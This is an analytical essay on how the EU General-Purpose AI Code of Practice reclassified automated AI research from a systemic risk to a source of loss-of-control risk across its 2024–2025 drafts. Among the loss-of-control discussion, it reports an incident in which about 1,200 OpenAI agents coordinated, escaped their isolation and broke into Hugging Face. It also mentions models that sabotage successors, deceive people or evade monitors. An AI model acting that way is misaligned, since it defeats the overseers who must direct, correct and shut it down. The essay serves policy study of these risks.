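# Automated AI research and development as a systemic risk in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

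## The AI Act and automated AI research before November 2024

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they meet the European Union's rules for the most versatile AI models. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 14 November 2024, listed "Automated use of models for AI Research and Development" as one of six systemic risks. The second draft, five weeks later, no longer listed it as a separate risk, and the final Code of July 2025 includes it only as a source of risk and as one way humans could lose control of a model.

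### What the AI Act regulates

The Code serves the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of the Act covers AI systems and their uses, but a separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines these as models that show significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of downstream products. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. This exception complicates the Act's coverage of automated AI research, because AI companies tend to use their newest models in their own research before anyone outside the company sees them.

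The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic only if it meets several further conditions. It must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of the harm they do. That harm can be to fundamental rights, public health, public security, safety or society in general, and it must either have happened already or be reasonably foreseeable. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model's maker through the firms that build on it to the people who use their products.

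Automated AI R&D easily meets the condition about capabilities, since only the strongest models can do much research. The rest of the definition is harder to apply. Faster research causes injury only through what it produces, so deciding whether an injury is "reasonably foreseeable" means predicting both what the research will produce and what harm that will do. It is also unclear how work inside one laboratory spreads along a value chain, except through the models it eventually produces.

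Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model enters the systemic-risk class if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations on approximations of real numbers. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach that total in about twelve days. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission's guidelines allow companies to contest the presumption.

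Training compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities, and automated AI R&D would make it less reliable. Much AI research aims to get the same capabilities from less computation, so the faster that research goes, the more models could fall below a fixed compute threshold while matching the largest models of a year earlier. Article 51 partly addresses this by requiring the Commission to amend the thresholds when technological developments make that necessary, and it gives algorithmic improvements as an example. In the text as it stood in July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations.

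Article 55 of the EU AI Act places four duties on providers of models in this class. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it fail. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

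The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is the most relevant here because it covers the sources of those risks and includes risks that stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. If a provider eventually sells a model, the duty appears to cover what the model did in the laboratory beforehand. It is less clear whether the duty covers a model that is never released, because of the exception in the definition.

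*Article 56* of the EU AI Act leaves it to codes of practice to specify which risks a provider should look for. The codes should identify the type and nature of the systemic risks and, where appropriate, their sources. A type is a kind of risk, such as cyberattack. A risk's nature is a set of attributes, such as whether anyone intends the harm and how suddenly it occurs. A source is a capability, tendency or circumstance that can give rise to a risk but is not itself a risk. The main later change in the Code's treatment of automated AI R&D was to reclassify it from a type of risk to a source.

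### Who wrote the Code, and what signing it proves

Thirteen outside experts led the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. According to the European Commission, the AI Office appointed them. One group handled transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models. The other three handled systemic risk, with one covering its identification and assessment, another technical mitigation, and the third mitigation through governance. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical mitigation.

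The experts had nearly 430 submissions from a public consultation, and the European Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), also mentions a workshop with model providers. Hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society took part and had two weeks to comment on the first draft. The chairs had begun work only in October and wrote in the draft that they had lacked the time for detailed proposals.

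Providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate that they meet their duties until a harmonised standard appears, meaning a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Only the standard brings a presumption of conformity, under which the authorities assume that a company following it complies with the law. The first draft's preamble stated that adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, later described such codes as having "limited legal effect" and removed the Commission's power to give one general validity across the Union.

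Providers that decline to sign the Code still have the duties in Article 55, though, and a provider that follows neither a code nor a standard has to show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. The Code's list of risks therefore has some influence even on companies that don't sign, since it is the obvious benchmark for their own methods.

### How AI models could speed up AI research

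Automated AI R&D is the use of AI models to do the research and engineering that produce new AI models, including writing training code, running experiments, generating data and fixing whatever breaks. It ranges from a programmer accepting a suggested line of code to a company where models choose the experiments, run them and write up the results for a few supervisors. The concern is mostly about companies of that kind.

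Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which models that get better and faster at research add to the effective research workforce, which then builds better models. Bengio, a member of the drafting group, is among the paper's authors. The loop can run quickly because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. The paper estimates that once models reach expert level at roughly today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

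Several factors could keep AI progress from accelerating. Easy ideas run out, so each further advance takes more effort. Experiments need computing power, training needs data, and a large training run can take three months or more however skilled its designers are. Economists model the first of these factors using *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI research is fully automated, progress slows if *r* is below 1, holds steady if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 across three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed it, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Both conditions are uncertain, because the estimates come from limited data and Chan and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stall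 progress.

Then there is the work that models can't do. Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters; the numbers here are an illustration and measure no real laboratory. Suppose a research project takes one unit of time, and models can do a share *p* of it *s* times faster than people. The rest still takes 1 − *p*, the automated share shrinks to *p*/*s*, and the project as a whole speeds up by

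$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

With *p* = 0.8 and *s* = 10, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times faster, not 10. Even infinitely fast models would make it only 5 times faster, because people still have to do a fifth of the work. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law. It can also be read as a warning that a laboratory could see modest gains for years and then very large ones. With *s* = 100, automating 95% of the work gives a speed-up of about 17, and automating the last 5% raises it to 100. The formula understates the speed-up if staff whose tasks have gone to models help with the remaining work.

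It is easy to pick the wrong number for *p*. According to Anthropic figures quoted by Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, but in August they completed only 26% of its R&D work with no more than high-level supervision. In January 2025, two months after the first draft, AI's share of the code was still in the low single digits, so the drafters were writing about something that had barely started.

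Automating AI research raises concerns about oversight as well as speed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can increase the need for oversight, because models produce more work for people to check. It can also make people worse at overseeing the research, because those who no longer do it themselves lose the practice that would help them spot mistakes. In the worst case that Chan and colleagues consider, a model with aims its developers never intended corrupts the training of its successors. They also acknowledge that models could accelerate safety research, in which case the gap need not grow.

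The most striking incident in their paper happened during security testing. Roughly 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI, each supposed to work in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is decent evidence that a laboratory can lose track of its own agents, but not much evidence about whether agents would sabotage a successor model.

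### What lawmakers and companies had already written

The EU AI Act's closest reference to automated AI R&D is in Recital 110, which gives examples of systemic risks that "international approaches" had identified. (Recitals explain a law's purpose and have no binding force of their own.) One example is the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". The last three words relate only loosely to automated AI R&D, because they concern something a model might do and the recital doesn't mention the pace of research. The recital lists control separately, as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Drafters could cite the recital to support either listing automated AI R&D as a risk of its own or including it among dangerous capabilities.

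Companies had been much more specific. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as three companies that had published detailed safety policies before sixteen companies made joint commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. All three policies had a threshold for AI research. The companies have since rewritten them, so what follows describes the policies as they stood in November 2024.

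The newest threshold was in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October, a month before the first draft of the Code. A model would cross it by being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, or by causing "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling, which is growth in training compute after allowing for better methods. Anthropic defined "dramatic" as two years of growth, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, in a single year. It estimated that average at 35-fold a year by multiplying 4.2 for more computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after training. The last factor was an informal guess. Two such years give 35², which the policy rounds to a thousandfold.

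Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic, at a minimum, to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft by non-state attackers. The company also expected to need a strong argument about the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals. For early warning, it would test whether a model had reached an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic said it set the threshold because the capability "could greatly increase the pace of AI development". The first draft's entry uses exactly the same phrase, and the drafters very likely took it from Anthropic's policy, although they don't credit it.

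OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) treated AI research as part of "model autonomy", together with the ability to replicate and to acquire resources. A model reached the "high" level if it could carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks on a production codebase that amounted to a significant step towards self-improvement. It reached "critical" if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and validating a way to double compute efficiency. OpenAI would deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower after mitigation, and would stop developing any that still scored "critical". The company's reason was the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle in which a system's improvements make it better at improving itself. OpenAI first revised this text in April 2025, as Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*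 (2025).

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had two capability levels for "Machine Learning R&D". At the lower level, a model could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. At the upper level, it could automate the entire research process at a fraction of the cost of human labour. The company worried mainly that someone who obtained such a model and had enough computing power could misuse it to build other dangerous systems. Google DeepMind planned to have the framework working by early 2025, so it was still a plan when the first draft of the Code appeared.

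The three companies had settled on much the same capability but feared different things from it. They all treated automated research as a warning sign they could test for, not as a harm in itself, and finding it would call for stronger safeguards against whatever came next. OpenAI called its categories "tripwires". The Code's drafters instead put the capability itself on a list of risks.

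## The first draft of November 2024 and its six systemic risks

The first draft, written by independent experts and published by the European Commission, classified systemic risks in a single commitment, Measure 6. Its taxonomy followed Article 56 of the Act in covering the types, nature and sources of systemic risk. Signatories, the providers that sign the Code, would use the taxonomy as the basis for assessing and mitigating these risks.

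### The taxonomy

Measure 6 lists six types of risk that signatories "will treat" as systemic, so a provider that signed the Code could not dismiss any of them as irrelevant.

| Type | What the entry covers | Harm it mentions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber offence | Offensive capabilities, such as finding or exploiting vulnerabilities | None |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Dual-use science that helps people develop, design, acquire or use such weapons | Weapons attacks |
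| Loss of control | Inability to control powerful autonomous models | None |
| Automated AI R&D | Much faster AI development, with unpredictable results | None |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Large-scale persuasion, manipulation, disinformation and misinformation | Election interference, loss of trust in the media, oversimplified knowledge |
| Large-scale discrimination | Illegal discrimination against individuals, communities or societies | The discrimination itself |

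Three of the entries don't specify a harm: cyber offence, loss of control and automated AI R&D. A harm from cyber offence is easy to imagine, such as a hospital's network going down. A harm from loss of control is a little harder to imagine, and connecting automated AI R&D to a harm takes several more steps.

Signatories "may" also identify further systemic risks. The drafters suggested major accidents, large-scale privacy infringements and surveillance, and other large-scale damage to areas such as critical infrastructure, economic stability and human agency. The model-hosting company Hugging Face criticized this division between compulsory and optional risks in *EU AI Act* (2024), a public summary of its comments on the draft. It argued that the most likely systemic harms were accidents from hasty commercial deployment, such as AI-written code causing a global outage like the one that followed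 a failure at the security company CrowdStrike. Under the draft, a provider could leave that risk out of its assessment but had to include automated AI R&D.

The second part of the taxonomy has eight dimensions for describing a risk's nature:

- its origin, in a model's capabilities or its distribution
- the actor driving it, which may be a state, a group, an individual, an AI agent or nobody in particular
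- whether anyone intends it
- whether it has a precedent
- how its probability compares with its severity
- how quickly it materialises
- how visible it is while it does
- the course of events, which may be linear, recursive, compound or cascading

The draft did not apply these dimensions to the six types. Automated AI R&D would have been an odd case. A provider's own staff drive it deliberately, for ordinary commercial reasons, while any harm is probably unintended. It has no precedent, and outsiders would struggle to see it because it happens inside a company. Its course is what the draft calls "recursive", meaning that it involves feedback loops, since better models can do better research.

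The third part lists three groups of risk sources. One group is dangerous capabilities, such as autonomy, long-horizon planning and situational awareness. Another is a model's propensities, such as a tendency to deceive people, resist changes to its goals or collude with other models. The remaining group covers a model's affordances and its social and technical setting, including its access to tools, human oversight, how easily someone could steal the model, and how well society can cope with misuse.

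The list of capabilities includes "self-improvement, and ability to train other models", so the drafters had listed much the same thing as both a capability and a type of risk. They did this with cyber offence and persuasion as well, but there the type of risk implies that someone uses the capability against someone else. For automated AI R&D, it adds only that a developer uses the capability and that research speeds up.

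### What the entry on automated AI R&D covered

The entry on automated AI research consists of a title and one sentence. The drafters wrote that using models to automate AI research "could greatly increase the pace of AI development", and they warned that "unpredictable developments" in models with systemic risk might follow.

The wording is loose almost throughout. The draft sets no minimum for "automated use", so read literally the term covers a coding assistant that completes an engineer's line of code. Only the word "greatly" suggests that the drafters meant something larger. "Unpredictable developments" could mean that nobody can forecast what the next model will be able to do, or that nobody can follow how it was developed. The first would mostly trouble regulators and the public, while the second would mostly trouble the company's own researchers.

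The chain also ends, oddly, in more models "with systemic risk", a legal class that already includes the model doing the research. Any harm would have to come from what those later models do, and the other five entries (cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, discrimination and loss of control) already covered much of that.

The entry added a concern about the pace of progress. If a laboratory made five years of progress in six months, the people who test its models, defend networks against them or write rules for them might be badly unprepared for the next release, even if the models followed every instruction and managers approved every experiment. Because the entry was separate from loss of control, a signatory would have had to assess this possibility even if it was confident that it controlled its own models. This seems to be the best reason for having a separate entry, but the drafters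 did not state it explicitly.

### Whether faster research meets the Act's definition

The drafters wrote that signatories in doubt about the taxonomy should interpret it in light of Article 3(65), the Act's definition of systemic risk. They also asked commenters what criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic, so they did not regard their list as settled.

Automated AI R&D most clearly meets the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) sets out three ways to read "specific". The strictest requires that less advanced models not pose that category of risk at all, which would exclude many familiar risks, since older models can already help with disinformation or cyberattacks. The middle reading, which the paper concludes prevails, requires the level of risk to be significantly higher in the most advanced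 models. The loosest requires only that the most advanced models have the relevant capability, even if others have it too. Substantial automation of research meets all three. Large-scale discrimination has trouble meeting the first two, because less advanced models can discriminate just as much.

The requirement of a significant impact on the Union market is harder to meet. A model working inside a laboratory has little reach, so the impact would have to come from actual or foreseeable harm. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* argues that the "Union market" should be understood broadly, to include fundamental rights as well as commerce. This helps with harms such as discrimination, which are real but hard to price, but it helps less here because the entry doesn't identify any harm to commerce or to fundamental rights.

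A defender of the entry could reply that people can foresee the harm even if they can't predict its form. Under Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, systemic risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle, and the recital's examples include an event that sets off a chain reaction. If research speeds up enough, dangerous capabilities become more likely to arrive before anyone has built defences against them. Assessing each new model separately could miss this, because the danger comes from how quickly one model follows another.

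I find no such reasoning in the entry itself.

Awkwardly, that argument would also make automated AI research and development what the drafters themselves called a source of risk, which is something that makes other harms more likely or brings them about sooner.

The last requirement is that the risk can spread at scale across the value chain. If automated research left a hidden defect in a successor model, every product built on that model could inherit it. Speed doesn't spread in that way, and the entry is about pace and unpredictability and doesn't mention such defects.

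Hugging Face agreed about the classification, writing that the item was "not in itself a risk or even a hazard" and at best a risk factor for other risks. The European policy committee of ACM, a society of computing professionals, asked the drafters to remove it from the list of systemic risks (ACM, 2024). The objection is right as a matter of definition. Hugging Face also complained more broadly that the taxonomy favoured remote and speculative hazards. That complaint is now less convincing for this entry, because AI companies have since handed much of their own coding and research to models.

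Whether automated AI R&D is classified as a systemic risk or a source of one could matter in practice. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a paper by Theodoros Karathanasis, who asks whether providers will exploit the ambiguity of Article 3(65). The entry on automated AI R&D made this easy. The words "will treat" obliged signatories to include it, but a provider could cite the instruction to interpret the taxonomy through Article 3(65) and argue that the entry covered very little. If the draft had called it a source instead, providers would still have had to assess it, since Article 55 covers sources too.

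### From the entry to a decision

Automated AI R&D becomes a concern only above some level of automation, where every other risk on the list could arrive sooner. A model that fixes one bug in a training script is below that level. The companies' own safety policies also treated automated AI R&D as a threshold concern, but unlike some of those policies, the draft gave no figure for the threshold. The drafters' stated principles included "if-then" requirements, under which a model with capability X would need mitigations Y, but they left X and Y for providers to fill in.

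A hypothetical provider sells a model and also uses it for its own research. Measure 7 would have required it to adopt a Safety and Security Framework, the document setting out how it manages systemic risks. Under Measure 8, it would have had to consider the listed risks, including automated AI R&D, and under Measure 9, to analyse how the model could lead to each risk and how likely that was. The provider might have written that its research agents could speed up work so much that it would train a successor before anyone had finished testing the current model.

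To meet Sub-Measure 9.2, which requires indicators, the company samples 200 tasks from its researchers' recent work and measures the share that the model completes with only high-level supervision. Under Sub-Measure 9.3, it sorts results into three tiers (below 30%, 30% to 60%, and above 60%) and declares the top tier intolerable without safeguards. It picks 60% using Amdahl's law. If all tasks take equally long and the model does its share ten times faster than people, automating 60% of them makes research about 2.2 times faster, compared with 1.2 times at 20%.

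The current model completes 20% of the tasks, and its predecessor completed 10% six months earlier. Sub-Measure 9.4 asks for a best-effort estimate of when the company will develop a model that triggers its indicators. If the share keeps rising by ten percentage points every six months, it will reach 60% in two years. Progress might instead follow an S-shaped curve on which the odds of success, meaning completed tasks divided by failed ones, grow by a constant factor. The odds went from 0.111 to 0.25 in six months and must reach 1.5, so the number of months left is

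$$6\times\frac{\ln(1.5/0.25)}{\ln(0.25/0.111)}\approx 13$$

Two results can't settle which curve is right, and the draft had no rule that the company should plan for the earlier date.

Measure 10 requires testers to draw out the model's full abilities and try it in a system that reveals its maximum potential to pose systemic risks. This can change the model's tier, since a model that completes 20% of tasks as a plain chatbot might complete 35% with tools for running experiments. Measure 11 requires evidence at regular milestones during training, for example at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and a review of the risk assessment at least every six months during deployment. Six months is a long time if research accelerates, since research at ten times the old pace would make five years of progress in that period. The draft partly addresses this by also requiring a reassessment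 after any major change of circumstances.

Under Measure 12, the company assigns mitigations to each tier. In the middle tier, it protects the model's weights more strictly and has people check a sample of the agents' work. In the top tier, a person must approve every training run, and a separate system must monitor the agents. The company must also state where adequate mitigations do not yet exist, and there could be many such gaps for automated research.

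Now suppose the next model scores 64%, and the monitoring system misses a third of the sabotage that testers plant. The company records this in a Safety and Security Report. Measure 13 requires the company to base its decisions on this report and to give the AI Office the same version it uses internally. Under Sub-Measure 14.1, the company has already written down the conditions under which it will not proceed, and one of them is failed monitoring in the top tier. It therefore stops using the model for research and postpones the successor.

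Under Sub-Measure 14.2, the company can resume by improving and retesting its monitoring or by presenting a cost-benefit analysis. The second option is generous for this risk, because the company gets much of the benefit of faster research while the public bears much of the danger. The draft calls for rigour appropriate to the tier but does not explain whose costs and benefits should count.

A bigger weakness is that the company chose all the numbers. A competitor could sign the same Code, sample easier or harder tasks and put its top tier at 95%. A third party could set the limits instead. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts, in which between 51% and 78%, depending on the risk, agreed that red lines set by a third party would effectively reduce it. The survey covered critical sectors, democratic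 processes, weapons and discrimination, but not automated research, and it assumed competent regulators and good execution. Its results support outside limits in general but don't show what percentage to choose.

It was also uncertain how early these duties could begin. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development activity before a model reaches the market or goes into service. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act can still cover a general-purpose model once a company puts an internal system that uses it into service. The paper also argues that the separate exception for scientific research covers only models that a company develops and uses exclusively for that purpose. The invented provider sells its model, so it could not rely on that exception. A company that kept its best research model to itself would have a stronger claim to it. Location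 might matter too, since the European Commission's text of Article 3 defines putting a system into service for one's own use as use "in the Union", and many large AI laboratories do their research elsewhere.

The drafters knew the tiers were unfinished. They asked what the tiers should be, whether a standard or consensus was forming, and whether "severity" was the right word, given that the Act defines risk as a combination of severity and probability. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that aviation, energy and telecoms have measurable and widely accepted definitions of intolerable risk, whereas the study of frontier AI is too new to have any. Setting a limit for automated AI R&D was even harder, because in November 2024 no laboratory had automated enough of its research to show where the limit should be.

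## How automated AI research moved from a risk to a source of risk

The survey on the first draft closed on 28 November 2024, three weeks before the drafters published the second. They received 354 submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Office had promised to keep the responses confidential, so the only public ones are those that respondents published themselves, and very little of that material concerns automated AI R&D.

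### The feedback on the first draft

Hugging Face and ACM's European policy committee (ACM Europe TPC) both objected directly to the entry. Hugging Face thought the drafters had misclassified automated research, which was at best a risk factor for other risks. ACM Europe TPC's *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024) argues that it isn't a risk, because a faster pace of AI development "should not be seen as detrimental" to European science. ACM's argument is weaker because it doesn't address the possibility that faster research can be good for scientists and still outpace safeguards.

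Hugging Face also suggested that the drafters chose the listed risks because several large developers had already published safety policies on them and could be expected to accept them. This is plausible for automated AI R&D, since the entry shares a phrase with Anthropic's policy. Hugging Face objected that a few companies had chosen and framed these categories without outside scrutiny. It proposed grouping risks by how the harm comes about: careless deployment in critical settings, information security problems at scale, and abuse that models make much easier. Automated AI research doesn't fit easily into any of those groups.

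Industry groups had broader complaints. In its survey response, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the App Association wanted the taxonomy to cover only foreseeable risks reasonably related to a model's intended uses. Its answers on the taxonomy don't mention automated AI R&D, and its test might not have removed that entry. A laboratory that builds a model partly to do its own research intends that use, so the dispute would have been over whether the harm was foreseeable.

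Civil society groups mostly wrote about what the taxonomy left out. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) thought it neglected proven harms to fundamental rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) asked the drafters to name large-scale violations of fundamental rights as a systemic risk. ALLAI (2024), a Dutch AI policy organisation, listed other concerns, including job losses, declining skills and AI companies becoming too big to fail.

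The drafters next put automated AI R&D under human oversight, which none of these groups had suggested. Hugging Face's comment is the closest to the reason the drafters eventually gave, but they didn't credit it or any other submission, and no public comment explains the change.

### The second draft

The second draft, of 19 December 2024, had five compulsory risks. Cyber offence, weapons, manipulation and discrimination remained, and "loss of control" became "loss of human oversight". The drafters defined this last risk as an inability to oversee and control powerful autonomous AI, which could threaten public safety or bring about other systemic risks. Automated AI research, previously a separate entry, moved almost unchanged into this definition as one of several examples, alongside models that evade oversight or deceive people. The drafters wrote that a model's ability to automate AI research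 "could greatly accelerate" the field and lead to unpredictable developments.

The drafters also added automated AI R&D to the list of capabilities that signatories would consider when analysing risks. In a one-sentence explanation of the new approach, they said they had clarified that "model capabilities are not risks in themselves" but should count in the analysis. According to a note under the list, many of these capabilities have good uses, and a model with one of them doesn't necessarily pose a systemic risk.

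That explanation fits the other edits to the list. The drafters specified a harm for cyber offence (large-scale attacks, including on critical infrastructure) and for loss of control (threats to public safety), which the first draft had not done. Automated AI R&D had no obvious harm of its own, so it probably made sense to turn it into an example. This is an inference from comparing the two texts, since the drafters never explained their reasoning in that much detail.

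But the definition of loss of human oversight still "includes" a capability, even though the same chapter distinguishes capabilities from risks. ACM Europe TPC (2025), commenting on the second draft in January, counted eight of its twelve recommendations as adopted and complained that the drafters had ignored its request about automated research. That complaint was a fair reading of the definition, although the drafters had removed the separate entry.

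Signatories had to set risk tiers for every risk they identified, including a tier they would consider unacceptable. When automated AI R&D had a separate entry, providers needed tiers for it. After the merger, a provider could define its tiers for loss of oversight entirely through tests of deception and evasion, without deciding what level of automated research would be unacceptable.

### Automated AI R&D under the drafters' own criteria

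The second draft lists the considerations the drafters used to choose the compulsory risks. The drafters didn't explain how many of these a risk had to satisfy or how to weigh them, but readers can still apply them to the entry that was dropped.

The legal considerations come from Article 3(65). As before, automated AI R&D is clearly specific to the most capable models, but whether it has a significant impact is open to dispute. The drafters left out the Act's condition that a risk can spread along the value chain, which is the hardest condition for faster research to meet.

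The next group of considerations concerns the nature of a risk, and automated AI R&D fits most of them. One is whether harm can arrive too quickly for safeguards and decisions to keep up, which is nearly the same as the worry about fast research. Another is whether the harm compounds, as it might if better models keep producing better models. A third is whether a few actors can have a large effect, and only a handful of laboratories could automate research at the frontier. It is less clear whether the harm would be irreversible. A company can switch off its research agents, but it can't undo the publication of a method or the theft of model weights.

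The practical considerations give a more mixed result.

- **Coverage in international frameworks** is doubtful, since the nearest phrase in Recital 110 doesn't mention pace.
- **Assessment by providers** is feasible. A company can measure how much of its own research its models do far better than outsiders can, although it can't measure the pace of the whole industry.
- **Established practice** existed, in the capability thresholds of the company policies that METR had studied by August 2024.

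Large-scale discrimination, which stayed on the list, arguably meets the criteria less well. Older models discriminate too, and the harm is more likely to build up than to arrive suddenly. The criteria therefore don't explain why the drafters removed automated AI research and kept discrimination. The difference may be that the criteria on speed, compounding and irreversibility all refer to a "resulting" harm or course of events, so they are hard to apply until someone has said what the harm is, which is easy for discrimination.

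### The third draft and the dispute over discrimination

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, of 11 March 2025, cut the list to four risks: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It returned to the name "loss of control" because stakeholders found it clearer.

Automated AI R&D appears twice in the appendix to the Safety and Security section. Item 10 in the list of capabilities names it as a potential source of systemic risk. The definition of loss of control also includes capabilities for "autonomous AI research and development" that could lead to the "unpredictable emergence" of models with systemic risk "without adequate risk mitigations".

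The new definition no longer mentions acceleration, and "autonomous" suggests models that work with little human direction. But it does finally describe a clearly bad outcome, in which a dangerous model exists before anyone has prepared safeguards for it. This could happen even at a company whose staff control all their models. The definition explains why the pace of research matters more clearly than any other version does, but the drafters put it under loss of control, so a provider could argue that it applied only once control had failed.

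Being listed as a source of risk now had more practical weight, because signatories had to draw on the list to write at least one scenario of how each compulsory risk could lead to harm. The drafters also asked signatories to consider notifying the AI Office if they used a model solely to develop another systemic-risk model for the EU market. This addressed research inside a laboratory more directly than the risk list did, although signatories could easily meet a duty only to "consider" notification.

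The drafters removed the practical considerations, saying that these might change and could depend on a signatory's circumstances. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the draft's safety and security measures with what AI companies were already doing.

Most of the public argument over the third draft's list of risks was about discrimination, which the drafters had moved to an optional list along with privacy and other fundamental rights. They wrote that some of the dropped risks were serious, but that other parts of the AI Act and other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation, dealt with them better. CDT, in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), replied that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly covers fundamental rights and that Recital 110 mentions discrimination.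 A joint civil society letter published by CDT (2025) warned that the change would make the Code a poor model for later technical standards. The appliedAI Institute for Europe thought a Code that put existential risks first contradicted the Act's aims.

The drafters had a reasonable case that discrimination isn't specific to the most advanced models. Their argument that other laws already cover it is less persuasive, because criminal law already covers cyberattacks, which stayed on the list. Hugging Face also objected to the four remaining risks, and called cyber offence by far the most concrete of them.

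By this point, discrimination and automated AI R&D had both lost their separate entries. Providers had to assess loss of control in every case, and its definition included automated research, but they had to select discrimination as a systemic risk only if they could reasonably foresee that their model would pose it.

### The final Code

The final text, published on 10 July 2025, has the same four compulsory risks, now called "specified systemic risks". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists capabilities "to automate AI research and development" as point 11 among potential sources of risk (Appendix 1.3.1).

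The Code now defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This can arise from deception, self-improvement or models "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems", among other things. The second and third drafts had included the capability for automated research in the risk itself. The final Code, published in July, treats autonomous AI development as a possible source of the risk, consistently applying the distinction between risks and their sources that the drafters had made in December.

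| Version | Compulsory risks | Place of automated AI R&D | What the text warns of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Six | A risk of its own | Much faster AI development with unpredictable results |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Five | Example of loss of human oversight, and a listed capability | Much faster AI research with unpredictable results |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Four | Part of loss of control, and a listed capability | New models that emerge unpredictably, without adequate safeguards |
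| Final Code, 10 July 2025 | Four | Possible cause of loss of control, and a listed capability | People losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model |

### Fast research with people still in charge

Suppose a company's models make its research ten times faster, while managers approve every experiment and can shut down any model at any time. Under the first draft, the company would have had to assess this as a systemic risk. Under the final definition of loss of control, it seems to have no such risk to report, because its managers still control the models.

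The word "reliably" is open to interpretation. Managers who approve 500 experiments a day but have time to read only 20 of the proposals are probably not reliably directing the work, even if they could stop it. Badly supervised research could therefore fall under loss of control, but research that is both very fast and well supervised would still fall outside it.

Even well-supervised research could cause trouble if it produces new models faster than people can adapt to them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that network defenders need nine months to adapt to each major new model and can deal with only one at a time. If one such model appears each year, they keep up. If research triples in speed and three appear each year, they can adapt to only about 1.3 of them and fall behind by roughly 1.7 models a year. This could happen even if each model were only slightly more dangerous than the one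 before and its developer controlled it perfectly.

Signatories could still identify this risk under Measure 2.1 of the final Code, which requires them to list risks beyond the four specified ones that could stem from the model and be systemic. They start from the five areas of harm in Article 3(65), such as public health and fundamental rights. They then analyse each risk's characteristics, such as its nature and sources, and decide which risks are systemic.

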